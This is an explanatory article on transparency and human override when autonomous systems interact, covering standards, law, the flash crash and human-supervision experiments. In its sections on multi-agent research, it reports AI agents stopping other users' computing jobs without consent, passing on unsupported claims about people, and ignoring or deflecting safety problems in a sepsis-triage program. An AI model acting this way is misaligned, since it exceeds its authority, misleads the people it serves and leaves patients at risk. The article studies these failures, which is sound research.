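# Transparency and human override when autonomous systems interact: what law, business practice, engineering standards and contracts secure

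## What is transparency in an autonomous system, and who needs it?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes its own decisions in response to input, with varying degrees of human involvement. Driverless cars, delivery drones and care robots are autonomous systems. So is some software with no physical body, such as a chatbot, a program that recommends whether a bank should grant a loan, or an AI agent (software that uses an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks with tools, online accounts or other agents). These systems act on people and, increasingly, on each other. For example, two driverless cars may head for the same gap in traffic, drones from rival firms may cross the same airspace, and a buyer's software agent may negotiate with a seller's.

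Whether an interaction between autonomous systems ends well depends partly on transparency, roughly what each system discloses about itself, and partly on override, a person's ability to stop or redirect it. Engineers have to build in both, and a law, company policy, technical standard or contract has to give them a reason to.

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI in which transparency was the most common principle, present in 73. But there is more agreement on the word than on its meaning. *Robots and Transparency* (Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, 2019) points out that in computing, a "transparent" process can be one that runs without the user noticing it, which is nearly the opposite of what the word means in the guidelines.

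The most usable definition of transparency comes from a draft standard, P7001, written by a working group of IEEE, a professional body of engineers that also publishes technical standards. IEEE published the final version as IEEE 7001 in December 2021. As Winfield and colleagues describe it, the draft defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to someone with a stake in the system. The information must be honest, bear on the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and come in a form and at a level of detail that the recipient can understand.

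A care robot that gives a soothing but false account of why it woke a resident fails the honesty condition. A brochure that lists the robot's features does not meet the condition on causes. A file with a million sensor readings is in the wrong form for the resident, though it might suit an engineer. Information about position and speed does count, because they are among the causes of what a machine does next. The definition mentions designers because people need to know many things that the machine cannot report while it runs, such as how the maker tested the system or what data went into training it.

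A newer international standard, ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), defines transparency more loosely. Under this standard, a system is transparent when stakeholders receive relevant information about it, which can cover its features, limitations, data and design choices. That definition suits a customer deciding whether to buy, but the IEEE definition is more useful to someone who wants to know why two robots have just collided.

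Explainability is one part of transparency: the extent to which people without technical training can find out a system's internal state and how it makes decisions. A system can explain a decision and still be far from transparent, because a true one-sentence explanation may leave out nearly everything that mattered to that decision.

### The older sense: knowing that it is a machine

Transparency also has an earlier, narrower meaning that is still in use. In September 2010, two British research councils, one for engineering and one for the arts and humanities, brought together technologists, lawyers, artists and social scientists to write rules for people who design, sell and use robots. The rules went online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016) later published them formally as *Principles of Robotics*. The fourth rule is that designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable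 users, and that a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". The concern was with products such as robot companions for lonely people, where a manufacturer could tell an attached owner that the robot had needs and charge for meeting them.

The group wanted anyone who met a robot to be able to "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and find out what it really was. They found this rule the hardest to word. They suggested visible bar codes or a register that owners could look up, but left open how to carry it out. Under a related fifth rule, it should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot, much as a car has a registered keeper. Boden and colleagues meant these rules to inform debate and expressly not to serve as hard law.

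Part of it has since become binding law. From 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), chatbots and other interactive AI systems in the European Union must tell users that they are dealing with AI. The law firm Goodwin, in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), describes the duty as covering systems designed to interact directly with natural persons, so on that wording it does not apply when two software agents negotiate with each other.

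Knowing that something is a machine is of limited use once it starts to move. A pedestrian who can see that a delivery robot is a robot still does not know whether it has detected her.

### When the information arrives, and what it is about

An autonomous system can provide information live or record it for later. Live information arrives while the system is acting, early enough for someone to act on it. Recorded information is stored in a log or an event recorder (a device that keeps time-stamped data on what a system sensed, decided and did) for later examination. Winfield and colleagues count both as transparency, but a machine can easily have one without the other. For example, a drone may broadcast its position every second but store nothing, which leaves an investigator with little to work from. A robot may keep an excellent log but have no display, so a person standing next to it can't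 tell what it is doing.

Data protection lawyers draw a similar distinction between prospective transparency, where a company tells people beforehand what it will do with their data, and retrospective transparency, where an auditor can later trace each step. Felzmann and colleagues discuss both. Prospective transparency doesn't provide live information, though. A user manual describes how a robot should behave, but nobody can learn from it that a wheel has just jammed.

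The other question is what the information is about. When two delivery robots reach a narrow doorway from opposite sides, information about each one can cover its identity, state, plan and reasons. Identity is which machine it is and who answers for it. State is where it is, how fast it is going and whether its brakes work. Plan is what it is about to do, such as go through first. Reasons are why it is about to do that. Its software may rank its parcel as urgent, or its camera may have missed the other robot. Knowing the plan is enough to avoid a jam in the doorway, but somebody needs to know the reasons to stop the same jam from happening every morning.

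A machine that knows its neighbour's position and speed often can't work out what that neighbour plans to do. Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination*, using a simulated six-lane highway on which automated vehicles asked a neighbour to slow down and let them change lanes. In one set of runs, each vehicle forecast the traffic by assuming that the vehicles nearest to it would hold their current speed. In the other, it had their planned paths. Vehicles completed 57% of the agreed lane changes with forecasts alone and 85% with shared plans. In denser traffic, the figures were 41% and 79%. Most failures occurred because the lane change ran out of time or the vehicle abandoned it when traffic developed differently from its forecast.

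Those numbers probably overstate the benefit of plan-sharing somewhat. The forecast was about as simple as possible, although assuming constant acceleration did no better. The researchers also computed the shared plans with the same model that drove the simulated traffic, so the plans were nearly always right, whereas a real vehicle can announce a plan and then change it. Still, the gap was 28 to 38 percentage points, so plan-sharing would keep an advantage even if much of that were discounted.

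### Who needs what

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, set out five audiences for transparency in a 2017 Robohub essay, *The infrastructure of life part 2*, and the IEEE standard kept them. The audiences' needs are independent, so a system can serve one audience well and another not at all.

Users need to know what the system is doing and why, explained simply enough that they can predict its behaviour. The standard example is an elderly person with a care robot. She should be able to ask why it just did something and get a plain answer, and ideally also ask what it would do if she fell. Bystanders and the wider public did not choose the machine, so they first need to be able to recognise it as a machine and learn what data it collects about them.

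The experts need more information, and they mostly need it later. A safety certifier, who decides whether a system is fit for use, needs evidence of how the maker checked it, sometimes including the source code and the origin of the training data. An accident investigator needs a record of what happened before the accident, ideally including the machine's internal decisions as well as its sensor readings. Winfield and colleagues model this record on the aircraft flight recorder. Courts, lawyers and expert witnesses draw on everything the other groups have, and may also look at how the company ran itself, for example whether it ever assessed the ethical risks of its product.

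Felzmann and colleagues add the business that deploys the system as a party with its own uses for explanations, whereas the IEEE list treats it only as a supplier of information. The business may want customers to feel comfortable enough to continue, or to click through and buy. An explanation chosen for these purposes can be true, but it isn't chosen for what it shows about causes. This is a reason to keep the honesty condition in the definition.

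Discussions of transparency usually leave out other machines as an audience. IEEE's published standard, *Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2021), places the transparency of one system to another outside its scope. Road engineers have done more with the idea. SAE, which sets many of the technical standards for vehicles, classifies what vehicles and roadside equipment can exchange in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025). In the simplest class, a machine shares its status, which *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025), an entry in FAME's EU-funded glossary, summarizes as "Here I am, and here is what I see." In the next class, a machine shares its intent, which the companion entry, *Intent-sharing cooperation* (2025), summarizes as "This is what I plan to do." A turn signal does this for human drivers. In the classes beyond these, machines can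 seek agreement on a joint plan, such as a merge.

For a machine, a meaningful form is a message with fixed fields that arrives on time. A braking controller cannot use the answer that satisfies the care-home resident. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey, lists the standard European message types, which carry a vehicle's status, road hazards, objects its sensors have picked up, and planned manoeuvres. These messages cover identity, state and plans well but include hardly any reasons. That seems fine for a lane change, since the car behind needs notice that its neighbour will brake but does not need the reason.

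How much a machine should rely on system-to-system transparency is less settled. A vehicle need not act on the intent that another vehicle shares, and it must drive competently whatever the others do. SAE adds that its document is not meant to suggest that automated driving needs such cooperation to be safe.

### Why override depends on transparency

Override is any means by which an authorised person stops, redirects, vetoes or takes over an autonomous system. It depends on transparency because the person has to know what the system is doing to tell whether it needs correcting, and then has to know whether it complied. Without a live report, she can't distinguish a stop command that worked from one that never arrived. Stopping usually means sending the system to a safe state, the condition it falls back to when someone halts it or it can't continue, such as a vehicle parked off the road.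 Somebody also has to be able to see whether the system reached that state.

IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of recommendations that led to the transparency standard, says that those who create a system should provide a way to override it. It also says that operators, the people or organisations that use the system and are responsible for its operation, should know when to question it and when to overrule it. But IEEE warns that as automated decisions become routine, operators grow less likely to question them and perhaps less able to, since they may not know how accurate the underlying data are or have the expertise to read the records.

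*CoSafe* (2026) shows what information is needed to correct an automated vehicle. In its scheme for mixed traffic, each automated vehicle uploads its position, heading, speed and planned path to a roadside unit at every time step. The unit sends a safer path to each vehicle it classifies as unsafe. This is not human override, because a machine redirects the vehicles, but a person doing the same job would need the same live data, including the planned paths. That person could also check from the next upload whether the vehicle had taken the new path, whereas a log read a week later would come too late for either task.

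### The four instruments

Law, business practice, engineering standards and contracts can require transparency and human override, or at least encourage them. The four differ in who makes them and in what happens when somebody ignores them.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Legislatures, and the agencies they empower | Everyone within the law's reach, willing or not | An authority can investigate, fine or ban |
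| Business practice | The company itself, or an industry group | Only companies that adopt it, for as long as they keep to it | Usually bad publicity and lost customers |
| Engineering standards | Expert committees at bodies such as ISO, IEC, IEEE and SAE | By themselves, nobody; in practice, whoever claims to conform | The maker loses its certificate or its claim to conform |
| Contracts | The parties | The parties, and rarely anyone else | The other side can claim damages or end the deal |

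In practice the rows overlap. Standards are voluntary, and ISO/IEC note that even a formal statement that a product meets one gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself. A standard gains legal force when a buyer writes it into a purchase contract or a legislature writes it into law. Business practice can also be tied to regulation. Xinhua reports that more than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code meant to help them comply with the EU's transparency rules. Contracts have the most obvious gap. Two companies whose robots share a pavement can promise each other any amount of disclosure, but a pedestrian knocked over by the robots is usually not a party to their contract.

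## Why is opacity more dangerous when systems interact?

Engineers who test an autonomous system on its own learn how it behaves when nothing reacts to it. When two such systems interact, each one's behaviour also depends on the other's rules, and usually nobody has seen both sets. The two can then cause damage together even though an inspector examining each separately would find no fault in either.

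Testing every combination of systems beforehand is rarely possible. Ten systems can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950, before counting groups of three or more. Disclosure about each system therefore matters more than it would if the system worked alone. But how much more depends on how the harm occurs. In some of the best-documented cases, the information was available and nobody used it.

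### Two pricing rules and a $23.7 million book

In spring 2011, a member of Michael Eisen's biology lab at UC Berkeley went to Amazon to buy a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book from 1992. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, offered new copies, the cheaper for $1,730,045.91. *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how Eisen kept reloading the page until he worked out why the price was so high.

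Once a day, profnath's pricing program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Each rule makes sense on its own. Presumably, profnath wanted to be the cheapest by a tiny margin. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and meant to buy one elsewhere if an order came in, trusting that some customers would pay extra for a seller with more positive reviews. If the rival's price is fixed, each program changes its own price once and then keeps it there.

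Against each other, the two programs never settle. One full round multiplies bordeebook's price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

so the price grows by about 27% a round, and after *n* rounds it is the starting price times 1.2684 to the power *n*. (Had the product been below 1, both prices would have slid towards zero.) The formula fits what Eisen saw. By bordeebook's rule, its price was about $2.2 million when the lab first looked. Two rounds later the formula gives $3,536,674, and Eisen recorded $3,536,675.57. Eight rounds after that, it comes within $50 of $23,698,655.93, where the price peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, because somebody had finally noticed, and bordeebook's followed it to $134.97. If the programs had used the same two factors all along, climbing from $134.97 to the peak would have taken about 51 rounds, or seven weeks at one round a day.

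If either seller had known the other's rule, it could have found the fault by multiplying the two pricing factors. Both prices were public, so each system's state was visible and only its rule was hidden. Eisen worked out both factors from the listings alone, but the sellers, who had the same listings, weren't checking them. He also points out that neither program had a sanity check on the prices it produced. Disclosing the rules would have been enough to prevent the loop, but a ceiling of, say, $1,000 in either program would have been an easier fix that required no disclosure.

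### The crash of 6 May 2010

Each round of the booksellers' loop took a day, so a person had weeks to step in. On 6 May 2010, trading programs in the US markets reacted to one another within seconds, and share prices collapsed and recovered in about 36 minutes.

The official account is a joint report by the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares. They released it on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's page of official documents, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the report at length and adds its own analysis of trading records.

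At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. E-minis are electronically traded futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of US shares. The company's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In a calm market this is a reasonable way to avoid overwhelming buyers, because the program sells slowly when trading is thin and faster when it is busy.

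But a high volume of trading doesn't mean that there are many willing buyers. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs can buy and resell within fractions of a second, were among the first to buy. They soon began passing contracts among themselves. By the joint report's count, they traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Each of those trades counted as volume, so it raised the number of contracts that the selling program would sell next. By a simple calculation, the 9% rule makes the program sell faster and faster if each contract it sells sets off more than about eleven contracts of trading in the next minute, because 9% of eleven is roughly one. Programs that repeatedly resell the same contracts could generate that much trading. Kirilenko and colleagues found that volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier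 in the day.

The E-mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28, offers to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of that morning's level, and an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds. The E-mini's price steadied when trading resumed, but many shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Some shares that had cost over $30 moments earlier sold for a penny or less. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its price before the fall.

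Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. As with the book, the programs did what their owners had built them to do. They tend to take the last few contracts available at the best price just before the price moves. On an ordinary day this only speeds up small price changes, but when prices are already falling it pushes them down faster.

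A day trader named Sarao also broke the law by spoofing, which is placing orders one intends to cancel to mislead others about supply and demand. *CAT Needed Now More Than Ever*, a column in the trade publication WatersTechnology, accepts that he deserved punishment but calls it far-fetched that he caused the crash by himself. That seems right, because the sell order and the fast traders' reactions can explain much of the damage.

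It is unclear whether disclosure would have prevented the crash. If everyone had known that the large seller was hedging and had no bad news, some buyers might have stepped in sooner. But Kirilenko and colleagues found that fast traders rush ahead of slower ones when they detect a coming surge of buying or selling, and announcing a sale of 75,000 contracts would have alerted them to one. The design faults are easier to identify, and the main one was that the selling program had no lower limit on price. The five-second pause required no disclosure. Kirilenko and colleagues favour more pauses of this kind, followed by an orderly reopening, over taxes or limits on fast trading. The timing of the recovery suggests that the pause caused it, though a single case can't prove this.

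The clear harm from opacity came afterwards, when regulators tried to find the cause. They could not identify it in their first report, on 18 May. By early July the CFTC had rebuilt the full record of orders for the E-mini, but that was one contract on one exchange. Shares trade in many places, and the SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012) describes a reconstruction that took nearly five months and still covered only an estimated 90% of the day's activity. Staff had to combine more than 5.3 billion records from four exchanges. Their attempts to use the other records had failed because they couldn't reliably remove duplicate orders or put events from different sources in the right sequence. They needed that sequence to establish whether buyers had vanished first from futures, as turned out to be the case, or from shares.

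The SEC responded by requiring a single database that tracks every order from placement to execution or cancellation. It had proposed real-time reporting but settled for 8 a.m. on the next trading day, so the database helps investigators but does nothing to stop a crash in progress. In an October 2025 fact sheet, *The SEC Must Not Kill The CAT*, Benjamin Schiffrin of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wrote that the database had only recently become fully operational. He objected that the SEC had just dropped some of its requirements for the database.

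### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Systems can also cause harm by failing to act. Psychologists have long observed that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, which they call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in teams of AI agents.

In the main experiment, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 27 cases, the fewest that would meet the safety goal, would cost $1,445 per patient even with no false alarms,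 so the agents had to choose between the two goals. The researchers gave the job either to a single agent or to a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. They ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five of Anthropic's Claude models.

Teams missed many more sepsis cases than single agents did. The share they caught was 59 percentage points lower with Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, 35 or 36 points lower with two other models, and at most 5 points lower with the remaining two. A more capable model doesn't reliably mean a wider gap, though. In a second task, where agents built a news recommender and had to keep misinformation out of it, Mythos Preview had the narrowest gap, at 3 points compared with 12 to 17 for the others. An operator therefore can't forecast how a team will behave from tests of a single agent.

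Any of the nine agents could have tested the finished program on real patient records, because they all worked from the same files and could run commands. Secrecy therefore hardly explains the failure, even though the agents did not share their reasoning. They mostly worked only on their own modules. At least one agent observed the program failing patients in only about 27% of the sepsis runs by unaided teams. Some agents that noticed a problem ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent.

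The researchers then tried various remedies. Averaged over the five models, four of them changed the results as follows:

| Remedy | What it added | Change in share of sepsis cases caught, against an unaided team |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | A channel in which all nine agents could post and read | +12.5 points (not statistically significant) |
| Safety document | A written safety specification, shared with every coder | +15.2 points |
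| Safety lead | One coder responsible for the whole program, with power to change any file | +26.4 points |
| Document and lead | Both of the above | +31.8 points |
| *Single agent, for comparison* | | *+24.1 points* |

The group chat, a form of system-to-system transparency, recovered most of the gap on Mythos Preview and none of it on Claude Opus 4.6. Review is another form, since one agent has to show its work to a second. It did not reliably help, whether the reviewers were specialists, fellow coders or the manager, and telling them to look for safety problems made little difference. The document disclosed what the whole team had to achieve. According to Srinivasan and colleagues, it worked by making coders more cautious within their own modules and did not lead them to test the whole program more often.

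Appointing a lead mainly changed who had authority. It gave one agent the job of looking at what every agent could already see, and permission to fix the problems it found. Telling all the coders that they were personally responsible for safety was not an adequate substitute.

Diffusion of responsibility explains the sepsis result well. When the researchers compared runs in which agents had tested, noticed and tried to fix problems to the same extent, the single agent's 24-point advantage fell to 4. On the news recommender, the same adjustment accounted for only 16% of the advantage, so most of that advantage has another explanation. The adjustment also can't prove causation, because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them. The safety score counts only the patients caught, so a program that treats everyone gets a perfect score. Some of the improvement may therefore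 be extra caution at the hospital's expense.

### Agents that serve different people

The agents in those teams at least had the same goals. When delivery robots or buyers' agents from different firms meet, each works for a different party. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this with five models in 77 scenarios where several users shared a scarce resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. Either a single coordinator served all the users or each user had a separate agent. The separate agents could message one another in some runs but not in others.

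Messaging helped agents share the computing budget, but they still did much worse than the coordinator. Between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent with a queue of jobs, and the budget was too small for all the jobs. With Claude Opus 5, agents achieved 7% of the best possible value without messaging and 30% with it, while the coordinator achieved 64%. On Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents. Adding a lead with no jobs of its own improved the results at every team size.

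In the clinic, messaging between agents helped little and sometimes did harm. Each agent had to fit an urgent patient into a full calendar by moving a routine appointment and rebooking the displaced patient. Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time without messaging and 69.5% with it. Even without messaging, all agents could read shared patient notes. When the relevant facts arrived over several calls, at least one agent had every fact about the urgency in 80% of the cases where an Opus 5 team missed a patient. Instructions on how to act on the facts helped far more than messaging. Telling agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives, and finish booking before ending the call raised success from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

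The personal-assistant scenarios came closest to a pure failure of transparency. Groups of users placed a joint food order or booked a trip, and one user made a specific request, such as eating early because of medication. In at least 94% of runs, agents sent the request to the agent placing the order. But that agent had received it before ordering in only 47–67% of runs, because the software delivered messages between the agent's turns. Agents that had received the request honoured it 56–68% of the time, compared with 19–36% for those that had not.

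Paliskara and colleagues then reran the scenarios that had failed. On Opus 5, 45.5% succeeded when run again without changes, and 47.4% succeeded when only a lead could place the order. Appointing a lead had helped with the computing budget, but here it made almost no difference. With a small change to the platform, which blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% succeeded.

In more than half of the Claude team runs, at least one agent also sent a message making a claim about a person that its information did not support. Claude Opus 5, one of the two models in those runs, judged which claims were unsupported, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human ones. Nor did they show that the unsupported claims caused the failures. Still, a channel that carries many unsupported claims does not meet the honesty condition for transparency.

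### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Whether disclosure helps depends a good deal on the systems' aims. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues sort failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Roughly, agents miscoordinate when they get in each other's way despite compatible aims, conflict when their aims clash, and collude when they cooperate at someone else's expense.

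Disclosure helps most with miscoordination. The simulated vehicles, for example, completed more lane changes once they shared their plans, but their software already had a way of using a neighbour's plan. Without that, sharing information may help little. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a test with groups of nine agents that all saw the same record of past successes. A group finished all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents chose option A and at least two chose option B. When the researchers gave each agent in a group a different number, one model's total requests for A hardly changed, at 158 against 160 out of 216. But the choices were better mixed within groups, and nine of the 24 groups finished all their jobs. Identical agents with identical information have no obvious way to decide who should do what, so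 even an arbitrary difference can help.

A common rule can settle the matter more directly. In another part of *Worse Together*, four agents had to get software fixes approved before a deadline that left too little time to approve every fix. Opus 5 teams achieved 81% of the best possible value, averaged over three scenarios. That rose to about 97% when the researchers told every agent the release manager's order of priority, even without a lead. Sharing that order was also disclosure, but of a decision a person had already made about whose work came first.

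Conflict is harder to resolve through disclosure, because agents that understand each other perfectly may still compete for the same thing. In one computing-budget scenario, the users' jobs needed 288 million tokens, the units in which AI companies meter use, but the budget was 100 million. Some work had to go unfinished however openly the agents communicated. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and on Qwen3.8-max often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores, but the affected users still had a legitimate complaint, because nobody had authorised those agents to override anyone. The agents lacked an agreed way to decide whose jobs take priority, which has to come from the operators or from whoever owns the shared resource.

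Disclosure between systems can make collusion easier. If profnath and bordeebook had shown each other their pricing rules, they could have fixed the loop, but they could also have used the rules to keep both prices high. Customers would be better protected if the sellers had to show their rules to a regulator and not to each other.

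## How much transparency is enough, and when does it do harm?

Disclosure takes up an operator's attention, and the information may reach a rival, an attacker or thousands of other machines that all act on it at once. Designers therefore have to decide how much an autonomous system should disclose, and to whom. The best evidence on the right amount comes from experiments, many of them for the military, in which one person supervises several unmanned vehicles.

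### What to put on an operator's screen

Many of these experiments use a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sorts what a system can show its operator into three levels. Level 1 is the system's current state, its goals and its proposed actions. Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account. Level 3 is the predicted outcome, how likely the plan is to succeed and how uncertain the prediction is. For a drone about to search a harbour, level 1 might be that it will start at the north quay, level 2 that it is the fastest drone with enough fuel, and level 3 that it should arrive in six minutes unless fog slows it down.

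Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator with little time may manage with levels 1 and 3 instead of all three. They expected more transparency to increase workload, because there would be more to read. They didn't expect it to produce more trust, since an operator who learns that a system is unreliable ought to trust it less.

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*. Participants sent a mixed group of unmanned vehicles on missions. For each mission, a planning program recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as its second choice. In three of every eight missions, Plan A was wrong because of outside information, such as an intelligence report or what the commander wanted. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three transparency settings. The first showed only the basic plan, the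 second added the program's reasoning, and the third also added its uncertainty.

The first two columns of figures below are based on results in an Australian defence review, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017). The last column combines them, weighted for five good and three bad recommendations in every eight missions.

| What the screen showed | Accepted Plan A when it was right | Rejected Plan A when it was wrong | Right choice overall |
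|---|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

People who saw only the basic plan did little better than someone who accepted Plan A every time, who would have been right in 62.5% of missions. Showing the reasoning helped about equally with good and bad plans. Notes about uncertainty, such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed", helped almost entirely with the bad ones, presumably because they gave people a reason to look again. Neither response time nor workload rose, although Chen and colleagues had expected them to.

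In other experiments, information stopped helping beyond a certain point. In one by Wright and colleagues, which Bhaskara reviews, participants guided a convoy through a city while a program suggested route changes. When the program gave its reason, such as dense fog ahead, people accepted fewer bad suggestions. When it also gave the age of that information, the improvement disappeared. The researchers thought the added detail left people unsure what to make of the warning.

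The wider evidence favours transparency overall, but only slightly. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 experiments and found a general trend in favour of transparency, with only two reporting a higher workload. However, 12 of the 17 used participants with no expertise in the task, and some samples were as small as ten. Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi statistically pooled ten studies and could not establish that transparency improves performance on average.

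Skraaning and Jamieson's study, one of the few in the review with experts, gives reason for caution about supervising autonomous systems through a dashboard. Licensed nuclear plant operators responded faster and reported less workload when their displays showed what the automation was doing to individual components. In a later experiment, where software ran the whole plant, operators noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked plant readings less often when separate displays showed the software's activities. They may have been watching the software instead of the reactor.

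### Catching the machine's mistakes

A supervisor improves safety mainly by rejecting bad advice, because when the advice is good the machine would have got it right without her. The newest experiments are less encouraging than Mercado's about whether supervisors do this.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, gave students a similar task. A program recommended one of two vehicles for each mission and was right 80% of the time. The fuller display added graphs of how the program had scored each vehicle on speed, fuel and how easily others could spot it. In the first experiment, with 73 students, it raised acceptance of correct advice from 88% to 92%. It did not help students reject wrong advice, and it made them more inclined to agree in general. When the researchers pooled six of their own experiments, they found that fuller displays made people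 faster, more trusting and more accurate overall, but no better at rejecting wrong advice.

The results may differ from Mercado's because the errors came from different sources. Bhaskara notes that the supporting information in Mercado's experiment was always accurate, because the planning program made mistakes only about factors outside the program. In Tatasciore's task, if the program overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, its graph also left out the rain. People could find the error only by comparing the graph with the map, and a neat graph gives them little reason to do that.

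Uncertainty notes might help here, as they did in Mercado's experiment, but their form probably matters. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) found, in the same kind of task, that displaying the automation's confidence did not improve accuracy. An operator can use a specific doubt about fog to decide what to check, but a confidence rating only indicates how carefully to check.

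Tatasciore and colleagues also tested letting operators ask for more information when they wanted it. Participants chose the fuller display on only about four missions in ten, although there was no penalty for doing so, and about a fifth never chose it. Participants chose it more often for missions they found difficult, but not for missions where a mistake would cost them more money. Their decisions were no more accurate than with a fixed display.

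Removing the recommendation also has drawbacks. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) showed 142 students vehicle data with and without advice on which vehicle to pick. Without advice, the students were better at telling whether the data were accurate, which suggests that they read the data more carefully. But they also made slower and worse choices, and extra data significantly improved their choices only when accompanied by advice.

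In some cases, showing people how a model works makes them worse at correcting it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple formula. All the participants with a formula saw the same apartments and the same predictions. Some also saw how the formula weighted each feature, such as $350,000 per bathroom, while others saw only the prediction. The researchers also varied whether the formula used two features or eight.

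One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula overpriced it because it took no account of how few bedrooms there were. Anyone who could see the $350,000 weight had enough information to spot the fault. Yet in the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights corrected the price less than those who didn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices, gave the same result. People who saw the weights of the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what it would predict, so they understood it but didn't use that understanding to check it.

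The likely reason is that the weights drew attention away from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the formula, and those who then saw the weights corrected the mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, the disadvantage of seeing the weights all but disappeared among participants who saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments. The note added text to the screen, so the amount of information can't be the whole problem. The participants were members of the public, and a trained inspector might do better. But a supervisor watching six robots has less time for each robot than these participants had for each apartment.

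### When every machine learns of the same shortcut

Long disclosures don't tire machines, but disclosure can also harm them when they all respond sensibly to the same accurate information. Road traffic is the standard example.

Suppose that 4,000 vehicles travel from the same start to the same destination, with a choice of two routes. The northern route begins with a narrow road, which takes T/100 minutes when T vehicles use it, and continues on a wide road, which takes 45 minutes however many use it. The southern route has the wide road first and the narrow one second. If one route carried more vehicles than the other, it would be slower and some drivers would switch, so the traffic splits evenly. Each narrow road carries 2,000 vehicles, and everyone's trip takes

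2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

There is also a two-way link between the midpoints of the two routes, which takes no time to cross. At first no routing system knows about it. Then all of them learn of it, and a vehicle can take the northern narrow road, cross over and finish on the southern narrow road. Even with every vehicle on it, a narrow road takes 4,000/100 = 40 minutes, which is less than the 45 minutes on a wide road. So every routing system picks the two narrow roads, and the trip takes

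4,000/100 + 4,000/100 = 80 minutes.

Every vehicle loses 15 minutes, and none can regain that time by returning to its old route, which would now take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

In the original Braess paradox, from 1968, building a new road can lengthen drivers' trips. *Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) studies a version in which the road already exists and some drivers learn about it. The paradox occurs when those drivers' trips become longer than before.

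Travel times depend heavily on how many vehicles receive information about the link. If *k* vehicles receive it and the others split evenly between the old routes, each narrow road carries 2,000 + *k*/2 vehicles. The trip then takes 40 + *k*/100 minutes for the informed vehicles and 65 + *k*/200 minutes for the others.

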